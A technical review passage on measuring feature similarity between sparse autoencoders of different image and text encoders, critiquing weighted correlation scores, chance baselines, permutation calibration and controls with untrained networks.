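- It includes any constant level of activation. A feature that is always close to 10 has the same total as one that is at 100 on a tenth of the inputs and at zero otherwise. Correlation ignores the constant part, so the first feature could get a large weight on the strength of variation that hardly matters to the model.
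- It depends on where the activations are recorded. Cornet and colleagues record them before TopK. In the toy example of the city-name vector, the city-name feature gets 42% of the total before TopK and all of it afterwards, although it is the only feature that the SAE used.

The formula in Cornet and colleagues' paper has no ReLU, so a feature's activations can be negative, like the code feature's encoder output of −0.14 in the toy example, and its total weight could be too. Cornet and colleagues don't mention clipping negative values in the paper or in the instructions published with their code, so anyone reusing the score would need to check the code for this step. With negative weights, a weighted average can fall outside the range of the values it averages. Two features with weights 3 and −1 and correlations 0.4 and 0.8 would have a wMPPC of (1.2 − 0.8)/2 = 0.2. Summing activations after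 TopK would largely avoid the problem. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) and Ognev and colleagues both use post-TopK activations for their correlations.

It seems best to report both the weighted and unweighted scores, along with the top few features' share of the total weight.

### Scores for image and text encoders

The study uses three groups of encoders. CLIP, DFN and SigLIP2 are vision-language models, each with an image encoder and a text encoder trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. DinoV2, ViT and MambaVision are image encoders trained without captions. BERT and DeBERTa are text encoders trained without images. To compare an image encoder with a text encoder, Cornet and colleagues gave the pictures to the first and the captions to the second.

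They used three collections: COCO, 61,642 image-caption pairs from LAION-2B, which come from the web, and 8,189 pairs from Oxford-102 Flowers. The average scores for the ten large encoders were as follows, with the source before the arrow:

| Inputs | Layers | Image → image | Image → text | Text → image | Text → text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | All | 0.463 | 0.204 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| COCO | Last | 0.265 | 0.213 | 0.173 | 0.249 |
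| LAION | All | 0.470 | 0.146 | 0.140 | 0.524 |
| LAION | Last | 0.187 | 0.119 | 0.122 | 0.308 |
| Flowers | All | 0.548 | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.447 |
| Flowers | Last | 0.377 | 0.133 | 0.166 | 0.281 |

Smaller versions of the encoders scored slightly higher on COCO and showed the same pattern. All of these averages are well above what Cornet and colleagues got in a control with shuffled images.

In every row, encoders of the same modality share more than encoders of different modalities. Part of this gap is unavoidable because a caption mentions only a few of the things in a picture. An image feature for a background detail therefore cannot have a good counterpart among features computed from the caption, however similar the two encoders are.

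More surprisingly, training an image encoder and a text encoder together seems to matter little. At the last layer on COCO, CLIP's image encoder scored 0.220 with CLIP's own text encoder as the target and 0.203 with BERT, which was trained without images. DinoV2, which was trained without captions, also scored higher with CLIP's text encoder than with BERT, and by a larger margin (0.254 against 0.216). So CLIP's text encoder probably has somewhat more features for visible things than BERT, but CLIP's image encoder gains no obvious advantage from having been trained with it. One possible reason is that CLIP's training rewards a picture and its caption for having similar vectors overall, which does not require each image feature to have a single matching text feature.

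These comparisons hold the source fixed and vary the target, which is the safer way to use wMPPC because changing the source also changes which features are averaged and how they are weighted. On COCO with all layers, SigLIP2's image encoder scored highest of the five image encoders for every text target, and DinoV2 scored second highest. These two may score higher because more of their weight is on features that are easy to match, rather than because they have more in common with text.

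The published commands specify the same CLIP text model, ViT-B/32, for both the large and the base size. This may only be an error in the instructions, but the scores for the large CLIP text encoder may have come from the base model, so anyone reproducing them should check.

#### All layers and last layers

On COCO, restricting the comparison to last layers lowers the scores between image encoders but not those across modalities. Cornet and colleagues conclude that most of what image and text encoders share is in the last layers. This inference is reasonable. With fewer target features, each source feature's best match can only stay the same or get worse. Since the cross-modal averages still did not fall, the source features in the last layer must have better counterparts, on the whole, than those in earlier layers.

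A second experiment helps explain the drop between image encoders. Cornet and colleagues trained two SAEs on each layer of CLIP's two encoders and compared every layer with every other. In the image encoder, early layers scored much higher than later ones, and layers far apart had little in common. Leaving out the early layers therefore removes many of the best matches. In the text encoder, the scores were similar for every pair of layers.

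#### COCO, LAION and Flowers

Cross-modal scores were lower on LAION than on COCO. Cornet and colleagues suggest that LAION's captions describe their images less well, since people wrote COCO's captions for each picture while LAION's come from web pages. They emphasise the last layers, where the image-to-text average fell from 0.213 to 0.119. But the image-to-image average also fell there, and captions play no part in comparing two image encoders. Something else must have lowered the scores, perhaps the smaller number or greater variety of images used to train the SAEs.

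The scores for all layers are better evidence for the caption-quality explanation. The image-to-image average hardly changed between COCO and LAION, but the image-to-text average fell by 28% and the text-to-image average by 17%. On Flowers, the image-to-image average rose while the image-to-text average fell, which is also consistent with that explanation. Caption quality probably affects wMPPC, but by less than the last-layer scores suggest.

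Averages over many encoders can also hide differences between them. At the last layer, the text-to-text average rose from 0.249 on COCO to 0.308 on LAION. The increase came entirely from SigLIP2's text encoder, which rose from 0.22 to 0.52, and DeBERTa, which rose from 0.23 to 0.41. The average for the other three fell from 0.26 to 0.20.

### SigLIP2's text encoder as source and target

SigLIP2's text encoder has the most lopsided scores in the study. On COCO with all layers, it scored 0.045 as the source against CLIP's image encoder and 0.131 as the target. Cornet and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to concepts that image encoders lack.

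Their own results on the other collections make this doubtful. The table below averages the published scores between SigLIP2's text encoder and the five large image encoders, and between it and the four other large text encoders:

| Inputs | Layers | To image encoders | From image encoders | To text encoders | From text encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | All | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
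| COCO | Last | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| LAION | All | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| LAION | Last | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Flowers | All | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Flowers | Last | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

The large asymmetry with image encoders appears only on COCO. On the other two collections, the scores in the two directions are close, and in three of the four rows SigLIP2's text encoder scores slightly higher as the source. If the asymmetry came from a general surplus of concepts in the encoder, it should not depend so much on the collection.

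A surplus also doesn't explain why SigLIP2's text encoder is such a poor target. An encoder that represented everything the image encoders do and more would score low as a source but high as a target. But every image encoder matched SigLIP2's text encoder worse than it matched any other text encoder, on all three collections. Even SigLIP2's own image encoder scored only 0.153 with it as the target at the last layer on COCO, compared with 0.249 for BERT.

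This is odd, because SigLIP2 is good at matching pictures with text. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reports that the model outperforms comparable models at retrieving images from captions and captions from images, often by a large margin. Its text encoder must therefore capture much of what is visible in a picture. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, also found close matches between image and text features in SigLIP2. They trained separate SAEs on the image and text vectors of four vision-language models, using COCO, and found pairs of features with correlations of 0.8 or more. Paired features usually pointed in different directions, which would lower a cosine score but does not affect correlation.

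One explanation is that most of the weight in SigLIP2's text encoder lies on a few features that have little to do with images, perhaps ones that track caption length or punctuation. These features would lower the encoder's score as a source even if hundreds of less active features had good visual counterparts. Its scores against other text encoders fit this explanation. On COCO with all layers, it scored 0.578 with BERT as the target, so its most active features seem to be ones that other text encoders also have. An unweighted MPPC would test this directly. If it were much higher than 0.05, the weights would be responsible for the low score.

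The weights cannot explain the low scores as a target, however, because the formula does not use the target's weights. The scores in both directions could be low for more technical reasons. The single vector recorded for each caption may not be where this encoder summarises it best, or the encoder's SAE may have split visual concepts over many features, each with only a weak correlation. Negative weights, if the code allows them, could also distort the score as a source.

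*SPARC* (2025) offers some independent support for Cornet and colleagues' reading. It trained SAEs jointly on several encoders and tested how well the features active in one encoder could reconstruct the activations of another. The text encoder of SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP2, was the hardest to reconstruct. Features from other text encoders explained 57% to 60% of its variance, compared with 74% for its own features, so it seems to contain information that other text encoders lack. But this finding is about text encoders, and when SigLIP2's text encoder is compared with other text encoders, it scores higher as the source than as the target. The two results are hard to reconcile, and a general surplus of concepts is not the most likely explanation of the asymmetry on COCO.

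### Comparative Sharedness for two models

A wMPPC describes a whole model. To find out which features account for a difference between models, Cornet and colleagues score them one at a time. Take a source model $M$ and two other models, $A$ and $B$. The Comparative Sharedness of feature $i$ is

$$\Delta_i^{M \to A,B} = S_i^M \,(\rho_i^{M \to A} - \rho_i^{M \to B})(\rho_i^{M \to A} + \rho_i^{M \to B})$$

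The first bracket measures how much better the feature matches $A$ than $B$. The second favours features that match at least one of the models well. Multiplying out the brackets gives a simpler form:

$$\Delta_i^{M \to A,B} = S_i^M \left[(\rho_i^{M \to A})^2 - (\rho_i^{M \to B})^2\right]$$

Apart from the weight, Comparative Sharedness is therefore the share of the feature's variance explained by its best match in $A$, minus the share explained by its best match in $B$. With a weight of 1, some examples are:

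| Correlation with A | Correlation with B | Difference | Comparative Sharedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The difference between the correlations is the same in the first two rows, but the feature with a strong match in $A$ scores more than twice as high. Cornet and colleagues intended this, because a correlation of 0.5 is weak evidence that $A$ has the feature.

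In the last two rows, a feature with correlations of 0.95 and 0.75 outranks one with correlations of 0.55 and 0, even though the first has a good counterpart in both models and would count as shared with $B$ at a threshold of 0.7. A high Comparative Sharedness therefore does not guarantee that a feature is missing from $B$, and it is worth checking both correlations before concluding that it is.

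The weight can affect a feature's score more than the correlations do. A feature with correlations of 0.5 and 0.4 scores 0.09 with a weight of 1 but 0.90 with a weight of 10, which would rank it above a feature with a weight of 1 and correlations of 0.8 and 0.3. Weights vary widely in practice, so the top of a ranking will tend to contain very active features, including some that differ only modestly between the models. Ranking the features again without the weights would show how many of the top features owe their place to their weights. A negative weight would be worse, because it reverses the sign and gives a positive score to a feature that matches $B$ better.

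The weight is a sum over all inputs, not an average, so running the same collection twice would double every score without changing the ranking. The scores are therefore useful for ranking the features of one source model on one collection, but their absolute values mean little outside that setting.

### Comparing groups of models

One model may lack a feature by accident, so Cornet and colleagues extend the score to groups. For a group $G$ that should share the feature and a group $H$ that should not, they use the worst match in $G$ and the best match in $H$:

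$$\Delta_i^{M \to G,H} = S_i^M \left[\left(\min_{g \in G} \rho_i^{M \to g}\right)^2 - \left(\max_{h \in H} \rho_i^{M \to h}\right)^2\right]$$

To score well, a feature needs a good match in every model of $G$ and no good match in any model of $H$. Suppose a feature with a weight of 1 has correlations of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 with the three models in $G$, and 0.3 and 0.35 with the two in $H$. Its score is 0.4² − 0.35², or about 0.04. Without the third model in $G$, the score would be 0.7² − 0.35², or about 0.37, so one weak match can remove almost all of a feature's score.

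Adding a model to $G$ can lower the minimum but not raise it, and adding one to $H$ can raise the maximum but not lower it. If the weight is positive, neither addition can raise the score. Scores from studies with groups of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and a study with larger groups will find fewer features above any fixed threshold.

Group averages would be less sensitive to a single model. In the example, the score would be 0.30 with the weak match and 0.46 without it. But a feature could then score well even if some models in the group lacked it, so the minimum and maximum are better suited to claims about every member.

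### Features specific to encoders trained with captions

Cornet and colleagues used the group score to look for image features that come from training with text. They used CLIP's image encoder as the source, partly because it performs worst of the three vision-language models. Group $G$ contained the image encoders of SigLIP2 and DFN, and a second SAE trained on CLIP with a different seed. The second SAE filters out features that CLIP's dictionary would not reliably contain. Group $H$ contained DinoV2, MambaVision and ViT.

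They then inspected the top 1% of CLIP's features by score, which is 81 of 8,192, and sorted them into types. Afterwards they repeated the analysis with BERT and DeBERTa as group $G$, matching CLIP's image features against text features computed from the captions. Most of the types appeared again:

| Type | Images that activate the features | Also reported with text encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Children of a certain age | Birthday parties, brushing teeth, playing baseball | Yes |
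| Pets behaving unusually | Cats and dogs in ties or hats, or sitting on laptops | Yes |
| Rooms of the house | Bathrooms, whether the picture shows a sink, toilet or bath | Yes |
| Vehicles | High-speed, freight and steam trains together | Yes |
| Old photos | Grey, blurry pictures that look old | Yes |
| Regions of the world | Elephants, zebras and giraffes; pasta, lasagne and pizza | No |
| "To ride" | Horses, skis, bikes and jetskis | No |

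The most persuasive evidence comes from related features that did not score highly. A feature for African animals scored highly, but one for zebras alone did not. Features for Italian food and old photos also scored highly, while those for pizza and recent artistic black-and-white photos did not. An encoder can learn to group zebras from images alone because they look alike, but a caption-trained encoder is more likely to learn to connect zebras with elephants, which look different. This supports the view that captions teach image encoders to group things by meaning as well as by appearance.

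The list has some weaknesses as evidence, though. The top 1% always contains 81 features, however small the real difference between the groups, so the number is not a finding. Cornet and colleagues identified the types by inspection, without a comparison set. COCO has many pictures of bathrooms, trains, cats and dogs, and features for common subjects get higher weights, so some of the same types might turn up among any 81 very active CLIP features. Someone could test this by mixing the 81 with features of similar weight from the middle of the ranking and asking people to sort them without knowing which were which.

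The two groups of image encoders differ in their training images as well as in their use of captions. CLIP, DFN and SigLIP2 learned from very large collections of web images, while ViT and MambaVision learned from ImageNet, a collection built for classifying objects. The first group's features for old photos could come from seeing more old photos rather than from captions. Comparing encoders trained on the same images with and without captions would separate the two explanations.

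Cornet and colleagues go further and argue that the image features specific to vision-language models are really textual features. Besides the similar types, they cite the 16 features that appear in both lists of 81. Two random lists of 81 from 8,192 features would share fewer than one on average, so 16 looks like strong evidence.

But the lists are not independent, because both use the same weights and the same group $H$. Only the correlations with group $G$ differ. A very active feature with no good match in DinoV2, MambaVision or ViT is therefore more likely to rank high on both. If these common terms limited both lists to the same 410 features, or 5% of the dictionary, two random selections of 81 from those would have about 16 in common. A fairer baseline would shuffle the correlations with BERT and DeBERTa among features with similar weights and similar matches in $H$, rank the features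 again, and count the overlap. Of the other 65 features on the first list, some may have narrowly missed the top 1% of the second, which would still support the argument, while others may have no textual counterpart. Their correlations with BERT and DeBERTa would distinguish the two cases.

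## The score expected from chance and from the number of features

Best match gives every source feature a partner, even when the two dictionaries have nothing in common. With thousands of target features to choose from, a few will correlate with the source feature by chance, and the highest of these correlations tends to increase with the number of target features. Researchers therefore need a chance baseline, which is the score that two unrelated dictionaries of the same sizes would get on the same number of inputs.

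### How high the best chance match gets

Take one source feature and $N$ target features unrelated to it, all recorded on $L$ independent inputs. The correlation between two standardised features is the average of $L$ products, one per input. For unrelated features each product has mean 0 and variance 1, so the average is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{L}$. The probability that it exceeds a value $x$ is about $e^{-Lx^2/2}$, so about $N e^{-Lx^2/2}$ of the target features should exceed $x$. The best match should lie near the point where this number falls to one, which is

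$$\rho_{\text{chance}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{L}}$$

The table gives the result for one of the 8,192-feature dictionaries that Cornet and colleagues used and for the 590,000 Mamba features that Wang and colleagues searched:

| Independent inputs | 8,192 target features | 590,000 target features |
|---|---|---|
| 118,287 | 0.012 | 0.015 |
| 10,000 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The chance maximum depends much more on the number of inputs than on the number of features. Doubling a dictionary of 8,192 features raises it by about 4%, while halving the inputs raises it by 41%. The formula slightly overestimates the average chance maximum, which is closer to 0.011 with 8,192 features and 118,287 inputs.

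Cornet and colleagues give a more exact version, based on Fisher's transformation of the correlation coefficient:

$$P(\rho > x) = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\text{artanh}(x)\sqrt{L-3}\right)^N$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 inputs, the probability that the best match among 8,192 unrelated features exceeds 0.3 is about $10^{-206}$.

They also measured the baseline directly by taking two SAEs trained on the same CLIP image encoder, the small ViT-B/32, and shuffling the features' activations across the COCO images, so that paired values no longer came from the same picture. The wMPPC fell from 0.5854 to 0.0125, close to the 0.012 that the formula gives for dictionaries of that size (6,144 features). On COCO, even the lowest score between any two of the large encoders was 0.037, compared with a chance maximum of 0.014 for a search through 24 layers.

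The margin over chance is smaller on the flower photographs, where there are only 8,189 inputs. The chance maximum is about 0.047 for a last-layer comparison, and the image encoders scored between 0.066 and 0.070 with SigLIP2's text encoder as the target, so chance could account for more than half of each score. The last-layer average between image encoders also rises from COCO to Flowers, and a higher chance level may explain up to about a third of that rise. Cornet and colleagues report the shuffled control only for COCO, but repeating it on each collection would take little compute.

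Cosine similarity also has a chance maximum. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so $d$ replaces $L$ in the formula. For 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, the chance maximum is about 0.16, and collecting more data does not lower it. Real feature directions are not spread evenly over the space, which raises the chance maximum. In GPT-2, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found that the features least likely to reappear with a new seed occupied only about 60% of the available dimensions, as measured by effective rank. Confining all 32,768 directions to 60% of the space would raise the chance maximum to 0.21, still far below the usual threshold of 0.7.

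### Features that rarely fire

The formula fails badly for rare features. Suppose two unrelated features each fire once in a sample of 30,000 tokens. They have a 1 in 30,000 chance of firing on the same token, which would make their correlation exactly 1. If each source feature is compared with a dictionary of 32,768 such features, roughly two-thirds of source features would have a perfect match by chance. The formula gives a score of 0.026 for the same number of tokens and features.

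The next table shows the typical best match by chance in this setting if every feature fires equally often and with constant strength:

| Times each feature fires in 30,000 tokens | Typical best match by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, for about two-thirds of features |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.07 |
| 300 | 0.03 |

A feature that fires 10 times will usually coincide once with some feature in the other model, which gives a correlation of about 1/10. This estimate uses the numbers of tokens and features from Lan and colleagues' comparison of two Pythia models, although real dictionaries mix common and rare features. The filters in that comparison would not reliably remove these chance matches, because two features that fire only a few times and coincide once automatically share a top token.

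A baseline therefore has to keep each feature's firing rate. Cornet and colleagues shuffled each feature's recorded activations for this reason, since shuffling changes only their order. Random numbers from a normal distribution would not preserve the firing rate. The formula matched their result so closely partly because they recorded features before TopK, when nearly every activation is nonzero. After TopK, a shuffled control would probably score higher.

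Another way to hold firing rates fixed is to shuffle only within groups of similar frequency. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) did this with words when testing whether a probe could identify word categories from a language model's weights. It shuffled the category labels among tokens of similar frequency, length and type. The same method could work for features, with partners swapped only among target features that fire about equally often.

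### Calibrating a score by permutation

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turned shuffling into a general correction for similarity scores. They compute the score $s_{\text{obs}}$ on correctly paired inputs, then permute the inputs of one model $K$ times and compute the score each time. They sort all $K+1$ scores and take as a threshold $\tau$ the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ from the bottom. With $K = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, as in their simulations, that is the 191st of 201. The calibrated score is

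$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}} - \tau}{s_{\max} - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. A raw score of 0.30 becomes 0.26 if the threshold is 0.05, but only 0.07 if it is 0.25.

They also report a p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the observed one, divided by $K+1$. Its minimum is therefore $1/(K+1)$. With $K=20$ shuffles, as in *Learning to Read Out*, that is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a result is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if it exceeds every shuffled score.

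#### Width and depth

Gröger and colleagues studied measures that compare whole layers, such as CKA, and found that larger models get higher scores by chance. One reason is that their layers are wider, and chance correlations between the neurons of two layers add up when there are many neurons relative to the number of inputs. For unrelated, normally distributed activations with $d$ neurons in each layer and $n$ inputs, CKA is about $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 when $d = n$ and 0.89 when $d = 8n$.

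Measures based on neighbours are much less affected. Mutual k-nearest neighbours (mKNN) takes the $k$ inputs closest to each input in one model and calculates the fraction that are also among the $k$ closest in the other. With $n$ inputs, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width. For 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01.

The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, and the highest score expected by chance can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs, as it did for features. In simulations with unrelated layers, the highest CKA was greater for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

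Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not solve this, because the selection happens after the correction. For best-layer scores, Gröger and colleagues therefore use a second version of the method, in which they apply the same permutation to every layer of one model, repeat the whole search, and record the maximum. They set the threshold from the maxima of these shuffled searches.

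This correction weakened some of the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks converge on a common model of reality as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. Gröger and colleagues reanalysed 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images paired with text. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

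*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same calibration but reached a different conclusion about what agreement remains after it. The paper linked all the inputs in each model into one network with the smallest possible total distance, then counted the links that two models shared. Although this network describes the arrangement of the whole collection, agreement still rose with model ability. Agreement weakened when the distances also had to match. This suggests that the important difference is between which inputs are related and how far apart they are, rather than between local and global structure.

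#### Applying the method to feature matching

Width does not affect MPPC in the same way, since MPPC compares features one at a time. But searching all layers for counterparts is also a form of selection, so the shuffled control should repeat that search. This can be slow. At the speeds that Cornet and colleagues measured, 200 permutations would take about 34 hours for a search through two 24-layer models, but under four minutes for the last layers alone. For the larger search, shuffling and matching a random 1% of source features should estimate the chance average well enough in about 20 minutes.

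With text, the shuffle needs to move whole documents, because tokens from one document are not independent. A feature for French text may stay active throughout a document, and shuffling single tokens would break up these long runs and make the baseline far too low. Lan and colleagues' 30,000 tokens came from 100 samples of up to 300 tokens each. For features that vary only from one document to the next, the number of independent inputs is therefore 100, and the chance maximum for 32,768 features is 0.46 instead of 0.026. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees require interchangeable inputs, and that grouped inputs need permutations that preserve the groups.

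### How set sizes limit overlap

Some comparisons count the features that two sets have in common. Suppose one model uses 2,000 features from a catalogue of 10,000 and another uses 8,000, both sets chosen at random. On average they will share 2,000 × 8,000 / 10,000 = 1,600 features, which is 80% of the smaller set but 20% of the larger one. Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set, gives 1,600/8,400, or 0.19. Its maximum here is 0.25, when the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

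The same chance overlap can therefore look like strong agreement or hardly any. Subtracting it from the observed overlap, then dividing by the difference between the maximum overlap and the chance overlap, helps correct for this. If two models shared 1,800 features, with 1,600 expected by chance and a maximum of 2,000, the adjusted score would be (1,800 − 1,600)/(2,000 − 1,600), or 0.5. The number of features similarly limits one-to-one matching, since 8,000 features can match at most a quarter of 32,000.

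Dead features make the choice of catalogue important. In *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents*, Wu and Zhu (2026) trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the activations that one model sends to another in place of text. Only 50 ever fired. They listed the features active on each of nine tasks, such as mathematics and coding problems, and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.906 between tasks.

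The similarity of 0.906 between tasks could arise by chance if each task used nearly all the live features. Random sets of 48 features drawn from the 50 live ones have an expected similarity of about 0.92, compared with only about 0.006 for random sets of 48 drawn from the full dictionary of 4,096. Wu and Zhu recognise the problem and ask for null models matched for size. They compared tasks within one dictionary, but a comparison of two models could go wrong in the same way if its chance baseline included dead features.

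### Other controls

Shuffling the inputs is one of several possible controls, and each removes something different:

| Control | What it removes | What a high score on it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled inputs | Any link between the two models' activations | Luck in the search |
| Random pairing | The choice of partner | Similarity that does not depend on matching |
| Equal-size dictionaries | Differences in the number of candidates | That size did not produce the result |
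| SAEs on untrained networks | Everything the networks learned | Similarity inherited from the inputs |

Random pairing is a suitable baseline for questions about how matched features are arranged. Lan and colleagues used it for their SVCCA scores. For one pair of layers in two Gemma models, the matched features scored 0.70 and random pairs averaged 0.009. The baseline was higher for small groups of features. In two Pythia models, it was 0.05 for 228 features about time but 0.15 for 24 features about emotions. A higher score can therefore be weaker evidence. In another Gemma comparison, 21 features about countries scored 0.39 and 51 features about nature scored 0.30, but only the nature features clearly beat their random pairings (p = 0.01, compared with 0.07 for countries).

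Random pairing is a poor baseline for average best-match correlations. Two randomly paired features have a correlation near zero on average, while a best match is the highest of thousands of correlations. Almost any best-match score would therefore exceed the random-pairing baseline, even on shuffled inputs.

A researcher can equalise dictionary sizes by training new SAEs or by taking random subsets of the larger dictionary. Taking a subset requires less compute, but a subset is not equivalent to a small SAE, which may learn broader features to cover the same activations with fewer entries. If two target models score differently with full dictionaries but similarly with dictionaries of equal size, dictionary size probably caused the difference.

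Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, used two more controls for SAEs trained on the same vision encoder. In one, Li froze the second SAE's decoder directions at their random starting values and trained only its encoder. In the other, Li trained the second SAE on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations but none of their finer structure. Li counted a match as successful if removing either feature changed the vision encoder's output in nearly the same way. Between 12% and 70% of ordinary matches passed, depending on the vision encoder, layer and dictionary size. None passed with random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

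### Similarity inherited from the inputs

When two language models read the same text, a feature that fires on "Berlin" in one will correlate with a feature that fires on "Berlin" in the other, even if neither model has learned anything about the city. Shuffling the inputs cannot detect this kind of similarity because it removes every kind. Of the four controls in the table, only SAEs trained on untrained networks can detect it.

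*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared SAEs on Pythia models with SAEs on versions of the same models with randomised weights, and found that automated interpretability ratings of their features were sometimes similar. But the randomised models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens and, unlike those of the trained models, did not become more complex in later layers. Most of the nearly perfect matches between Pythia and Mamba were also single-token features, the kind most likely to appear in an untrained model.

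Lan and colleagues ran a control of this type. They trained SAEs on Pythia-70m and on a copy with random weights in every layer except the token embeddings. The arrangement of matched features was hardly similar, and only about 1% of feature pairs passed their filters. They took this as evidence that their main results reflect what the models compute and not just the sparsity of text. The result does support them, but the 1% is less striking than it looks, because only 2% to 4% of pairs passed in comparisons between trained models using these SAEs, which they trained on relatively little data.

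Their control also compares a trained network with an untrained one. Comparing two untrained networks, each with its own random weights, would better show how much similarity the inputs and the architecture produce by themselves. Their score could then be compared with the trained pair's. The SAEs should have the same size, training data and sparsity in both comparisons.

Work on other measures suggests that the inherited part can be large. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for meaningful features in the raw dimensions of three language models and of untrained copies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored between 0.763 and 0.844 and the untrained ones between 0.603 and 0.679. The untrained copies exceeded chance by a third to a half as much as the trained models did. The paper attributes this to similarities between the input embeddings, which random layers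 partly preserve. Very few individual features in the untrained models passed its threshold, so the average score was more misleading than the feature-by-feature results.

Image networks show the same effect. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) decoded an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. They also found that trained networks resembled an untrained one more than they resembled networks trained on a different task.

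In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the first layers of two image networks after adding enough random noise to dominate their weights, and got a CKA of 0.99. A trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on other images scored 0.95. The random networks scored higher because both preserved the similarities between the input images.

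To correct for this, Cui and colleagues make a table of how similar each pair of inputs is before it enters a network. They use regression to remove the part of each network's similarity table that the input table predicts, then compute CKA on what is left. CKA fell to 0.43 for the random pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, so the trained pair scored higher, as expected. In a further test, the corrected measure could tell related trained networks from random ones up to the fourth of eight blocks of layers, but rarely beyond it. The correction also assumes that input similarity has a linear effect, which is more plausible in early layers.

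A similar correction could work for SAE features. It would subtract each feature's average activation on the current token, then compute the correlation from what remains. Two features that respond only to the word "Berlin" would no longer match, while two that respond to "Berlin" mainly in articles about the Cold War still would. The correction would need enough occurrences of each token to estimate the averages.

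A match that also appears between untrained networks can still be real. Both models may have a feature for "Berlin", and someone who wants to transfer a probe for that word can use the match. But it is not evidence that training led the two models to the same features.

### Why beating chance is a weak claim

With enough inputs, almost any real correlation is higher than chance would produce. In a search through 8,192 features on the COCO images, only about 5% of unrelated source features would have a best match above 0.013. A match at 0.02 would easily exceed that threshold, although one feature would account for just 0.04% of the variance in the other. The same applies to the overlap of two sets. In the example with 2,000 and 8,000 features, chance overlaps have a standard deviation of 16, so an overlap of 1,650 would be statistically convincing, but it would raise the shared part of the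 smaller set only from the 80% expected by chance to 82.5%.

The chance hypothesis is also not very plausible, because it assumes that two models processing the same inputs have no relation at all. Many things could make their features correlate slightly, such as the length of a caption or the number of objects in a picture. If these common influences gave otherwise unrelated features correlations with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 8,192 would be about 0.21, and adding more images would not reduce it. On COCO, Cornet and colleagues' averages from image to text encoders were about 0.21. Those scores are far above the shuffled control, but weak influences of this kind could produce them even if the matched features had no specific concept in common.

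Two SAE dictionaries can score well on quality measures such as reconstruction, and match above chance, without having found the features that the networks use. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with frozen random encoders or decoders did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on several standard measures. When the decoder could move slightly from its random start, the SAE sometimes did better.

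A score is easier to interpret when compared with a lower reference point from untrained networks and an upper one from matching a model with itself. The small image encoders averaged 0.28 with each other at the last layer on COCO. That is more than 20 times the shuffled score, but about half the 0.59 for two SAEs trained on the same encoder.

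## How far two dictionaries of the same model agree

If SAEs recovered a model's features perfectly, two SAEs trained on the same activations would score 1 against each other. In practice they score much less. Two SAEs trained on CLIP's image encoder, for example, score 0.59. Differences between models can't explain this shortfall, because both SAEs were trained on the same model. The shortfall remains when the SAEs come from two models, and any real difference between the models lowers the score further. A cross-model score should therefore be judged against the same-model ceiling, which is the score of two SAEs trained on one model with different random seeds, and not against 1.

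### Training the same SAE again with another seed

Paulo and Belrose tested whether SAEs uncover a single objective list of features. They trained TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M (an MLP is the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). Each SAE had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's training text, in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the seed that set their starting weights.

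The two SAEs shared 42% of their features, where a feature counts as shared only if the encoder and decoder pairings match it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

These percentages depend on a fairly strict threshold. Features whose two pairings agreed had an average cosine similarity of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for the others. Since 0.72 is barely above the threshold, some features whose pairings agreed must have fallen just below it.

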